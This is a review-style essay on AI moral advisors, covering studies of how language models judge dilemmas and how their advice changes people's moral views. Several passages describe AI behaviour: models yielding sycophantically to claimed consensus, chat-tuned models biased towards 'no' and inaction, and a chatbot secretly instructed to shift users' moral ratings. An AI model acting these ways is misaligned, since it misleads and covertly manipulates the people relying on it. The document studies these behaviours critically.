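*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to Delphi's creators, raises two further problems. Delphi learns how probable each judgment is for a given situation, so its examples need to represent the situations that call for moral judgment, and nobody knows how to tell whether they do. Many of the judgments also aren't moral. One is that it's bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is medical advice. Another is that you shouldn't drink coffee if you're Mormon, which is a religious rule.

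These confusions may do little harm in everyday decisions, but they could matter a great deal to a doctor. "You shouldn't take him off the ventilator" might mean that he would die, that removing it would be wrong, or that a religion forbids it, and the doctor needs to know which. Delphi's examples also come from everyday life, so its answer to a crash dilemma would be a guess based on very different situations.

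General-purpose language models have largely taken over this role. Developers first train them to predict text, which teaches them many different moral views, and then adjust their answers using people's ratings and written guidelines. A model's moral advice therefore comes partly from the public's writing, partly from the raters and partly from company policy, and a user can't tell which of these produced a given sentence.

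Some companies publish the guidelines for their models. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told its models to take an objective point of view, to describe the significant positions fairly where a question has several, and not to steer users towards an agenda. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to be wary of promoting their own views and to encourage independent thinking. It also treats giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy as dishonest. Both companies thus want their models to act somewhat like the Socratic assistant. But a model still has to judge which questions are contested, and people can disagree about that too.

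### One question, four kinds of reply

Elena has two children and asks which of two kinds of self-driving car she should buy. One always protects its passengers, and the other gives everyone's life equal weight. Both are legal where she lives.

GenEth would need earlier cases on which ethicists agreed. They might have agreed that people shouldn't fit rigid steel bars to the front of a family car, because the bars protect the car a little but do pedestrians much more harm. If the ethicists gave Elena's choice the same scores as the steel bars, GenEth would recommend the impartial car and cite the earlier case as its reason. If some of them thought that parents have stronger duties to their own children, GenEth could only show her where they disagreed.

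Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would ask Elena what she values and then look for facts. It might find the simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, in which a less selfish setting made the car slightly less safe and other road users safer. Using the same evidence, it would recommend the impartial car if Elena counts everyone equally and the protective one if she puts her children first. It would refuse to answer if its programmers had barred advice about killing and thought her question fell under that ban.

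A Socratic assistant would ask whether she would want her neighbours to own the protective car when her children walk to school. It might also ask how much danger she would accept for someone else's child to spare her own a small risk. Among Volkman and Gabriels' mentors, the virtual Confucius might begin with her duties to her family, while the virtual Epictetus might ask whether she was choosing out of fear. These systems would help her understand her decision better but leave it to her.

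Delphi would answer in a few words, which might depend on how she described the car. She could describe the same purchase as "buying the safest car for my children," which resembles many things people approve of, or as "buying a car that would run over a pedestrian to save me," which does not. A current chatbot would probably set out the considerations on each side and might add a recommendation. Researchers have tested how much such recommendations change with the wording.

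Elena could reasonably use more than one of these. The simulation figures would help her whatever her values are, and the question about her neighbours might change those values. A verdict from Delphi would be the least useful, because it would give her neither facts nor reasons.

### What designers have to assume

If there are no moral truths, it is unclear what a moral expert would be an expert in. Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, reply that expertise doesn't always require objective truths. We recognize experts in film criticism, and we expect genetic counsellors to give well-reasoned answers even where their advice depends on values. For Rodríguez-López and Rueda, a moral expert is someone who can explain the reasons for different courses of action, and they argue that a Socratic assistant could qualify. *Limitations of Computational Morality* responds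 that the assumption that machines can have moral expertise still needs to be examined against what philosophers say about moral knowledge.

The comparison with film critics helps GenEth less than it helps some other designs. Someone who ignores a good critic risks only seeing a film they dislike, but an engineer who follows GenEth's principle may endanger strangers, who can fairly ask why the ethicists' opinion should count. Anderson and Anderson therefore need the stronger assumption that agreement among ethicists is good evidence of what is right. Using the principle also requires scoring each new case correctly, which takes some of the judgment that the principle was supposed to supply.

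Giubilini and Savulescu need to assume much less about moral truth, because their system's advice is conditional on the user's values. They defend even the built-in limits on practical grounds, as rules that let people with different moralities live together. But they have to assume more about the user, who must have decent values and be able to express them. These assumptions are easier to accept when the user is choosing only for herself, but Elena's values also determine the risk to pedestrians who may not share them.

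A Socratic assistant treats contradictions and false beliefs as faults, so its designer can stay neutral about which moral verdicts are true but not about what counts as good reasoning. Volkman and Gabriels assume that nobody yet knows the answers to many moral questions and that argument between moral traditions is the best way to make progress. The user needs time, patience and enough honesty to follow an argument to a conclusion she dislikes. Rodríguez-López and Rueda point out that people have good reason to seek advice when they are too personally involved to trust their own judgment. A parent choosing a car is in that position, and her involvement may also make her a poor judge of her own answers to the assistant's questions.

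To treat Delphi's output as moral advice, a designer has to assume that what people commonly judge to be right is usually right. The designer can avoid that assumption by calling the judgments descriptive, but then Delphi is reporting opinion, and Elena has to know that when she reads "It's okay". Chatbot companies similarly rely on users to distinguish between a survival rate, a common opinion and a moral recommendation, all of which a chatbot can give in the same confident prose.

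## How language models judge life-and-death dilemmas

A doctor can check a chatbot's survival estimates against what happens to her patients, but no outcome will show whether the chatbot was right that the younger patient should have the ventilator. Researchers have therefore tested models' moral verdicts indirectly, by checking whether the verdicts match what most people think, stay the same when the wording changes, and rest on sound reasons, and whether models notice options that the question left out. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

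### Agreement with most people

Researchers can compare a model's answers with the large set of human answers from the Moral Machine survey. In an early comparison, *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on the survey's dilemmas. The models mostly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but they tended to be more uncompromising.

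Those models are long out of date. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on up to 10,000 dilemmas each. The largest had about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and the smallest had 270 million. For each one he calculated the nine effects that the original survey had measured in people, such as the effect of age, and then the distance between the two sets:

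distance = √(sum of the squared differences between the model's nine effects and people's)

The effect of age among the survey's users was 0.49. A model that always spared the young would have an effect of 1, so if it matched people on everything else, its distance from them would be 0.51. A model that ignored age but matched people on everything else would be almost as far away, at 0.49, though it would give very different advice.

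Larger models' judgments were closer to people's. A tenfold increase in size cut the distance from human judgments by about 21%, so halving it would take a model roughly a thousand times larger. Size accounted for about half of the variation in this distance between models. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer to people, especially the small ones.

Some of this agreement may depend on how the questions are formatted. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers could change when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld. Takemoto's 2026 study uses the framework of his earlier work and gives every model the same prompts, so the objection may apply to it too.

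Even a perfect match with the survey would not show that a model's verdicts are right. The survey's respondents favoured executives over homeless people, so a model that gave status no weight, as German and EU rules require of cars, would match them less closely. Takemoto accepts that these dilemmas have no objectively correct answer, yet he describes closer agreement as more reliable moral judgment, which follows only if the majority is right. A model's agreement also gives the majority no independent support, because models learn from what people write.

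Models that agree on whom a car should save can also differ on related questions. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o on solutions to simple economic games. They trained one to pursue its own interest and the other to balance self-interest against a Kantian test of what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Both versions answered that a car should save the greater number. The self-interested version's stated willingness to buy such a car fell if family members would be on board, while the Kantian version's stayed the same. Elena could therefore get different advice about her children's car depending on which training objective the model's developers chose.

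Models also draw distinctions that many people would reject. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials on nine models, using dilemmas about people who differed in the kinds of characteristics that discrimination law covers. Every model showed significant biases, but the favoured groups varied with the model and the dilemma.

### Consistency

If rewording a question reverses a model's verdict, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong, although consistent verdicts can also be wrong.

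In an example from 404 Media, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. Language models tend to answer "no" both when asked whether you leave the call to help and when asked whether you stay on the call instead, even though the two answers contradict each other. A doctor could run into the same problem by asking whether to take a patient off a ventilator and then whether to keep him on it.

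The example illustrates a finding by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas, including one about medically assisted suicide, according to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing. Unlike people, they also tended to answer "no" whichever way the question was phrased. Both biases reappeared in a second study with reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, and in a third that used everyday conflicts from Reddit.

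A fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the biases. The version tuned to be a chatbot had both biases, while the untuned version and one tuned on data from psychology experiments had neither. The training that makes a model polite and cautious may therefore create the biases, though the evidence comes from one family of models.

The bias towards "no" is plainly a fault, because it makes advice depend on how a question is worded. The preference for inaction is harder to judge. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, warn against equating less bias with better decisions, and some deontologists would defend the preference. If Foot is right that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to help, an advisor should often tell people not to act. But her argument applies only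 when acting would injure someone. Dolan reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so Foot's distinction can't explain the whole pattern.

Newer models usually give the same verdict after ordinary rewording. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 on ten pairs of equivalent dilemmas. Each model gave the same verdict on both versions in nine or ten of the pairs. However, a model that always answered "no" would also have been consistent on all ten pairs, so this test can't show whether the bias towards "no" has gone.

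A doctor could also get a different verdict by switching chatbots. All five models agreed on 79 of Madur's 100 scenarios. On the other 21, mostly cases that philosophers also dispute, their agreement was close to chance. When Madur turned on the models' reasoning modes, an average of 6.7 of the 10 possible pairs of models agreed on these 21, up from 5.4. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because he had chosen the 21 for their disagreement, and agreement across all 100 scenarios barely changed.

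A model sometimes gives opposite answers to the same prompt. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports 1,000 answers to one trolley prompt from GPT-4o, by then an old model. The model answered "yes" to sacrificing one person 303 times and "no" 207 times. The rest were refusals or answers that took no side.

### Rankings that go round in circles

Suppose a commander uses a model to compare three targets of equal military value. Hitting target A would make civilians watch soldiers die, hitting B would damage an ally's tanks, and hitting C would destroy a religious site. The model rates A as morally worse than B, B as worse than C, and C as worse than A. No ranking fits these answers, so the commander can't use them to tell which target is least bad.

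Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, use this example to explain a test they ran on GPT-5.2 and four other models. The models read pairs of short stories, each about someone violating a moral principle such as fairness or loyalty, and chose the worse violation. The six sets of stories ranged from severe to mild, and each model saw every set in two orders, which made 60 sets of choices.

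In 36 of the 60 cases, the model's more probable choices fitted a single ranking, but it followed that ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 8 cases. Swapping the order of the stories changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, the swap moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad in the ranking by xAI's Grok. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, but its results stayed the same after the swap in only three of six sets. All five models answered without reasoning first, so they might do better if they reasoned before answering.

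When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, the confusion seemed to vanish. Four of the five models now had a neat ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, much like most people's. But for three of those models, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. An invented example shows how this can happen. The figures are the probability that a model gives each judgment:

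| | A is worse than B | B is worse than C | A is worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of stories | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Second set of stories | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

In the first set, A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. The second set reverses all three judgments. Yet the averages put A above B and B above C, as if the model had a stable ranking. Takemoto's comparisons with the Moral Machine also average over thousands of dilemmas, so a model could come close to human preferences on average without judging individual cases consistently.

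### Yielding to pressure

When people argue with its advice, a good advisor should change its verdict for a good reason but not for a bad one. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested this using 972,000 responses from nine models. They asked questions with two possible answers, then added a claim, without reasons, that experts or most people favoured one of them. The claim sometimes supported the answer in the researchers' answer key and sometimes the other one.

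On factual questions, strong pressure led the models to correct 40% of their wrong answers and abandon 32% of their right ones, so they had some ability to tell good corrections from bad. On moral questions, both figures were about 37%. Asking the models to reason step by step increased both kinds of change, and telling them to ignore the consensus reduced both.

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models yield to pressure on moral questions whether it pushes them towards the right answer or the wrong one. This goes further than their evidence, because before any pressure the models matched the moral answer key only 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the key, pressure towards the key and pressure away from it both contradict the model, so one would expect it to yield equally often to both.

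The results still show that some models are easily swayed. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68% of its "right" moral answers under misleading pressure, while GPT-4o abandoned 13% and a large Llama model 10%. These are older models, but a newer one is easy to test for the same risk. A doctor could tell it that most of her colleagues favour the younger patient, then tell it in a new conversation that they favour the older one, and compare its answers.

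### Whether the reasons are any good

Since people disagree about the right verdict, some researchers grade a model's reasoning instead. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight between −3 and +3. In the ventilator case, a model might gain three points for weighing the older patient's earlier arrival against the younger one's better odds, and lose three for telling the doctor to falsify the records. A second language model applies the criteria.

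The team checked whether the criteria favoured a particular conclusion by asking experts to write good arguments for opposite sides of 30 cases. The two sets of arguments scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. This suggests that moral reasoning can be graded without first deciding which side is right.

The 14 models in the main test satisfied an average of 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. (These averages come from the paper's table, and its text gives lower ones.) A Qwen3 model scored highest on weighing, with 65%, while GPT-5 scored 52% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 27%. The high scores for avoiding harm are less impressive than they look, because a reply that recommends nothing in particular also avoids harmful advice.

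The low marks should also be read with caution, because *MOREBENCH* mainly graded the reasoning that models wrote before their final answer, and for commercial models this was usually a summary. Longer reasoning had more chances to meet the criteria. Small models often beat larger ones from the same family, but once *MOREBENCH* corrected for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families.

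*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark designed for artificial moral assistants. It divides moral reasoning into two steps. A model first works out what an abstract value requires in a particular situation, then checks whether an action meets that requirement. In one example, a doctor called Lucas has a terminally ill patient who wants help to die. The first step is to get from the value of sanctity to the rule that Lucas should uphold the sanctity of life. The second is to conclude that helping the patient to die would break that rule.

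The models did worse on the first step. The best overall, a Qwen 2.5 model with a combined score of 62, produced acceptable reasoning 70% of the time on the first step and 97% on the second. Similarly, much of the moral judgment in GenEth went into scoring a case on each duty, before the principle was applied. Someone who accepts the value of sanctity might still deny that it forbids Lucas to help, and checking his action against the rule can't resolve that disagreement.

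The exact percentages are not very reliable because a small model did the grading, and it agreed with human judges on only 75% of test cases. Galatolo and colleagues tested only open models and left out those that reason before answering, so their results are weak evidence about the best current systems.

### Whether the reasons match the verdict

A model's good reasons are less useful if they have little to do with its verdict. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. They sorted the explanations using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to universal principles. About 86% of the models' explanations belonged to the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for human adults, and even the smallest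 model showed this pattern.

For most models, the explanations broadly matched the choices. But some, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave explanations from the top stages for choices that seemed to fit lower ones. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral decoupling" and suspect that models have learned in training how mature moral reasoning sounds without learning to reason that way.

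The mismatch is weak evidence for this suspicion, though the suspicion is reasonable. Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons, not their choices. In his best-known dilemma, a man, Heinz, could steal a drug to save his dying wife, and people at any stage can argue for or against the theft. A high-stage argument for obeying the law can therefore be coherent even though many people obey it for simpler reasons.

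Madur's results raise a similar doubt. He asked each model to name the ethical theory behind its verdict. Turning on the reasoning mode changed the verdict in 1 to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model, but changed the theory in 9 to 19%. If a model labels the same verdict utilitarian one time and deontological the next, a user can probably learn little from the label about how the model reached it. The reasons may still be good, but the user has to judge them on their merits and can't treat them as a record of that process.

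### Options the question left out

The best answer to a dilemma is sometimes a third option. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients could ask whether a nearby hospital has another, and an engineer could program a self-driving car to slow down before a bend.

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, collected 307 dilemmas with two options each and added two more options to each dilemma. One was a compromise that kept something from both sides, and the other changed the terms of the conflict, for example by bringing in someone the original dilemma left out. People chose one of the added options about 60% of the time, whether a person or GPT-5 had written them. The 15 language models tested chose one 41% of the time when a person had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had.

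Models may therefore favour options that sound like a model wrote them, which would be a poor reason to recommend those options to a doctor. But the human and GPT-5 additions were made to different dilemmas, so differences between the dilemmas could explain some of the gap.

The team also compared alternatives written by people with ones written by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5. Judges generally preferred the models' alternatives, which were better constructed, but there was a trade-off between construction and practicality. For example, a doctor who has ten minutes can't use a plan that takes a day to arrange, however well constructed it is.

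Choi and colleagues told the models to write these alternatives, so the study shows that models can produce a third option on request, but not that they would suggest one unprompted when a user presents only two. A user can therefore ask what else she could do before she asks which option is right.

### A language model in the driving seat

A few researchers have let language models choose a simulated car's manoeuvres, rather than only asking them about cars. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and guidance from Confucian philosophy. Such a system acts without asking anyone, so it is not an advisor, but it shows one way to turn moral principles into driving behaviour.

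The team used a language model to extract keywords from 131 Confucian texts and reduced them by hand to ten principles, including benevolence, moderation and propriety. They then prepared 135 example traffic situations, each with the relevant principles, some reasoning and a recommended action. An author with a doctorate in Chinese philosophy reviewed all the examples. At each step of a drive, the system finds the three examples whose vehicles are arranged and moving most like those around the car. It gives these to DeepSeek with a description of the scene, and DeepSeek chooses one of five actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on.

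A run succeeded if the car made 30 decisions without a collision. The team did 200 runs at each of three levels of traffic, and also tried versions with other kinds of guidance:

| Guidance | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with Confucian principles | 93% | 86% | 72% |
| Examples without any principles | 85.5% | 77% | 67% |
| Examples with general safety rules | 88% | 72% | 44% |
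| Examples without principles, plus instructions to drive cautiously | 93% | 76% | 55% |

The team also ran three rival systems from earlier research with the same language model. The best of them scored 85% in light traffic and 63.5% in medium traffic, and a different one did best in heavy traffic, with 47%. The Confucian version was slower than its rivals but much faster than the version told to drive cautiously. The principles seem to have helped, with scores 5 to 9 percentage points higher than in the same situations without them. It is less clear whether they helped because they were Confucian, since they came with reasoning that a philosopher had checked, and another set of principles might do as well after equally careful work.

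The simulation was much simpler than real driving. The highway had no pedestrians or cyclists, and the software had every vehicle's exact position and speed. The simulator also paused for each decision, whereas a real car keeps moving while a model composes its answer. Even so, more than a quarter of the runs in heavy traffic failed. None of the runs tested a crash dilemma, so the results don't show whom the system would protect if it could not avoid hitting someone. An engineer may learn more from the 135 examples than from the driving results, because she can read the examples before a car is on the road and reject any whose reasoning she thinks is wrong.

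## How machine advice changes people's moral judgments

A language model's advice about which patient should get a ventilator affects the patients only if it influences the doctor. Suppose the doctor thinks the patient who arrived first should get it. She asks a chatbot, reads that the younger patient should get it, and changes her mind. Afterwards she might say that she trusted the chatbot, that its argument convinced her, or that she was already leaning that way. She could sincerely believe her explanation and still be wrong about why she changed her mind.

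Experiments on machine advice measure several things that are easy to confuse. Psychologists usually measure trust by asking people how reliable or trustworthy an advisor is. Influence is how far people's judgments move towards the advice, whatever they say about the advisor. Some of that movement may come from the advisor's reasons, and researchers can estimate how much by giving some people a recommendation with an argument and others the recommendation alone. If someone would have changed their mind without the argument, they are showing moral deference, which is believing that an act is right or wrong because someone else says so, not because one sees why.

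### What people say about machine advisors

People say they trust machines less than humans on moral questions, even when the advice is identical. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, ran four studies with 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 people in Britain considered dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find the people hiding with it. The researchers then gave them advice for or against the killing and said it came from either a human expert or an AI. Participants trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it again, and would blame someone more for following its advice. They were also more likely to think it a fluke if they agreed with the AI than if they agreed with the human.

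Human and machine advisors both lost trust when they recommended sacrificing one person for the greater good. Some of the distrust came from participants disagreeing with the advice, but distrust remained after Myers and Everett adjusted for what each participant thought was right. It appeared even in cases like the switch version of the trolley problem, where most participants favoured the sacrifice.

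A utilitarian machine is therefore at a disadvantage both for being a machine and for being utilitarian, but the two don't make each other worse. In the second study, after the researchers adjusted for agreement, recommending a sacrifice reduced trust in human advisors more than trust in machines. Participants expected machines to give utilitarian advice and were more surprised when they didn't. Myers and Everett suggest that machines could therefore be useful for raising options that a person would be reluctant to mention. For example, a chatbot could raise the question of whether to take a patient off a ventilator to save someone else, which a junior doctor might hesitate to ask a colleague for fear of damaging their reputation.

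People can think well of advice while distrusting its source. In 2025, Dillion and colleagues found that people rated a language model's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert ethicist's (cited in Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*). These ratings don't show that the advice is right or that anyone would act on it.

### How far the advice moves them

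For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this in December 2022, two weeks after its release. Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They kept three answers of each kind and showed each participant one of them with either the switch case or the footbridge case. They told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor.

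The analysis included only 767 of the 1,851 Americans recruited, those who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. This exclusion was planned beforehand and makes sense for the study's purposes, but it means the results describe attentive readers. A chatbot's advice may sway people less if they only skim it.

The advice had a large effect. In the footbridge case, 63% of participants approved of pushing the stranger if ChatGPT had recommended it, compared with 25% if ChatGPT had advised against it. When participants thought the advice came from a human moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%. The gap was 38 percentage points for ChatGPT and 55 for the human advisor, but the difference between these gaps was just short of statistically significant. In the switch case, the advice also influenced participants' judgments, with no detectable difference between the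 two sources.

80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. This suggests, though only weakly, that they did not know how much it had affected them. A 38-point gap means that at least 38% of people would answer differently depending on which advice they read. But each of them would have given one of the two answers anyway, so the advice may have changed the answers of only about half of them, or as few as 19% of all judgments.

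The better evidence is what participants said they would have thought without advice. Krügel and his colleagues had assigned the advice at random, so both groups should have held much the same views beforehand. If people could discount the effect of the advice, the two groups would have given similar answers. Instead, those who had read an argument for the sacrifice said they would have favoured it anyway, and those who had read an argument against it said they would have opposed it. Participants thought other people were more easily influenced than they were themselves, and only 67% thought that others would have made the same judgment without advice.

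The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the advice to push, the advice not to push, or both changed people's judgments. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, added such a group in Japan. Without advice, 50.5% approved of the sacrifice in the switch case and 22.5% in the footbridge case. Advice changed people's judgments about the switch but had no detectable effect on the footbridge case, where Krügel and colleagues had found the largest shift. Ikeda's group without advice had answered an earlier survey, so the comparison is not fully randomized. Ikeda suggests that people hold on to judgments that rest on strong negative emotions.

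In *What Should (A)I Do?*, a dissertation with four studies, Wolff (2026) found that across nine sacrificial dilemmas, advice against the sacrifice made people more likely to refuse it, while advice in favour had little effect.

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 Japanese participants for their judgment, then showed them a counterargument from ChatGPT. About 32% reversed their judgment in the switch version of the trolley problem and 37% in the footbridge version. Everyone read a counterargument, so some might have changed their minds simply because the researchers asked them again.

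These results vary too much to give a single estimate of the effect, but they are more consistent on whether the source of the advice matters. Ikeda and Wolff, like Krügel and colleagues, found that machine advice influenced people about as much as human advice. General trust in AI did not predict who changed their minds in Ikeda's study or in Tamura's. People were easier to influence if they found the decision difficult, were unsure of their first answer, or habitually worried about making the wrong decision.

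### When trust and influence come apart

Landes, Francis and Everett measured trust and influence in the same people. They used everyday dilemmas, because few people ever have to choose whom to sacrifice. In one, you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then find you could get $300 online.

In one study, 189 people in Britain read advice that GPT-4o had written. Some believed it came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". Participants rated Shields as more reliable, and as more trustworthy when the advice was to be generous. But the advice influenced their judgments about equally whichever source they believed it came from. Average judgments after selfish and generous advice differed by roughly 13 points on a 100-point scale.

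The second study gave people a better reason for distrust. Its 490 participants first asked questions of a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had set up to be either helpful or useless. The useless version told someone whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work to try daily interpretive dance and buy at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of its advice at −33 on average, compared with 38 for the helpful version.

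Both groups then read the same sensible paragraph about the laptop or another everyday dilemma, supposedly from the AdviceAI they had been using, and the advice influenced them to the same degree. On average, judgments moved by 18.5 points out of 100, counting movement in either direction. Participants who had just read about the potted plants still said they trusted AdviceAI less and were less willing to follow it.

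Participants may have ignored the source's poor record because they were weighing the argument, and a good argument is just as good when it comes from an unreliable source. If so, the advice should influence them much less when the argument is removed. Otherwise, ignoring the record looks like a failure of judgment, since a poor record is normally a good reason to discount advice.

### Whether the reasons matter

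Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this with the footbridge case and 1,269 participants. They took two of ChatGPT's old answers, one for pushing the stranger and one against, and deleted the reasons from half the copies. The table shows how many people then approved of pushing him.

| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
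|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

Participants found advice more plausible when it came with an argument, but they were not detectably more likely to follow it, whichever source it supposedly came from. Krügel and his colleagues suggest that dilemmas are unpleasant, that any advice offers a way out, and that people find reasons for their choice afterwards. The published version, *Justification optional*, says more cautiously that advice "might" offer a way out.

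The researchers' evidence that people rationalize comes from participants who followed the advice. These participants gave ChatGPT less moral authority than the moral advisor but rated its identical advice as more plausible, as if to make up for the difference. But people who think little of ChatGPT's authority may follow its advice only when they find it plausible, which would produce the same ratings without any rationalizing.

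In their third study, Landes, Francis and Everett compared advice given with good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons. All 663 participants used the helpful AdviceAI and then read a recommendation to act selfishly. Some were also given the sensible argument from the earlier studies. For others, AdviceAI only restated the situation at similar length. The rest were told that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels approved of the higher price.

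Without any reasons, the recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. Adding the good reasons had no detectable further effect, although participants who read them were more likely to report that they had rethought their answer. When the recommendation came with the absurd reasons, people moved about 7 points the other way. Landes and his co-authors conclude that people first check machine advice for obvious faults, then defer to it if it "seems good enough".

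That fits the data well, but both experiments have a weakness. Anyone who reads that they should push one man to save five already knows the main argument for doing so. The AdviceAI that gave no reasons still recommended selling the laptop "for more money", which is the reason. A bare recommendation may therefore remind people of an argument they can supply for themselves, and a person who changes her mind because of that argument is not simply deferring. To rule this out, researchers would need dilemmas in which most people wouldn't think of the decisive reason.

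*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. The researchers gave 165 people in Russia 18 trolley-type dilemmas. Some participants answered after a supposed AI, which was actually recordings in a synthetic voice. Others answered after most of six actors on a video call, who all gave the same answer. The AI swayed people considerably more when it added a sentence or two of philosophical justification than when it gave only its answer. With the justification, it swayed them nearly as much as the unanimous group did.

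The justifications mentioned principles such as double effect, which participants are less likely to have thought of themselves, so reasons may matter more when they are unfamiliar. Or the philosophical vocabulary may simply have sounded impressive. The measure is also puzzling, because Venerina and colleagues count closeness to a set of reference answers as conformity but say they took those answers from the control group, which had no advice to conform to. The result leaves the question open, but it doesn't outweigh two larger experiments with clear measures.

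For the doctor, the practical difference is considerable. If reasons move her, she can take them to the next case and explain her choice to the patient's family. If the recommendation alone moves her, she has learned only what the chatbot said. (Whether it is wrong to defer in this way is a separate question.)

### Choosing an advisor

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), participants chose their own advisor, whereas the researchers chose it in all the experiments above. The 121 participants first filled in a questionnaire about their values, then saw eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three chatbots.

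One dilemma was whether to accept a promotion or have more time for one's children. If a user valued the people close to her more than achievement, the first chatbot would recommend family time because being present is how she cares for them. The second would also recommend family time, but its reason would be that declining now leaves her free to take a bigger offer later. The third would recommend the promotion because the extra money would help her care for her children in the long run.

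Participants most often said they would ask the advisor that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. They picked it 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the advisor that shared both their values and their decision, and 29% for the one that shared only their decision. Park and colleagues think people may want to hear an alternative based on what they care about.

That would be encouraging, but the "opposite" decision was the one that went against participants' questionnaire answers, and nobody asked them what they would actually do. A parent who values family highly may still want the promotion, and the third chatbot gives her a reason to take it. The study therefore can't show whether participants wanted disagreement or a good excuse for what they already wanted to do.

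The preference also disappeared when participants chose an advisor for specific tasks, such as handling an apology or screening job candidates. No kind of advisor was reliably more popular than the others, even for tasks where the advisor would only be consulted. This time participants chose without seeing the advisors' recommendations, and they could refuse all three. They refused 12% of the time for consulting, 27% for drafting a message they could edit, and 38% for letting the chatbot act on their behalf. The drafting tasks were different from the others, but consulting and acting involved the same six situations, so the rise from 12% to 38% is good evidence that people are more willing to take a machine's advice than to let it decide for them.

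### How long the change lasts

A change in a doctor's moral judgment matters more to a hospital if it lasts for the rest of the month than if it fades within an hour. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (April 2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral subjects.

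When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later it was 4.7. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Ratings of the acts discussed in the neutral conversations barely changed. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over the two weeks, but the difference between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant, so it is safer to say that the effect lasted.

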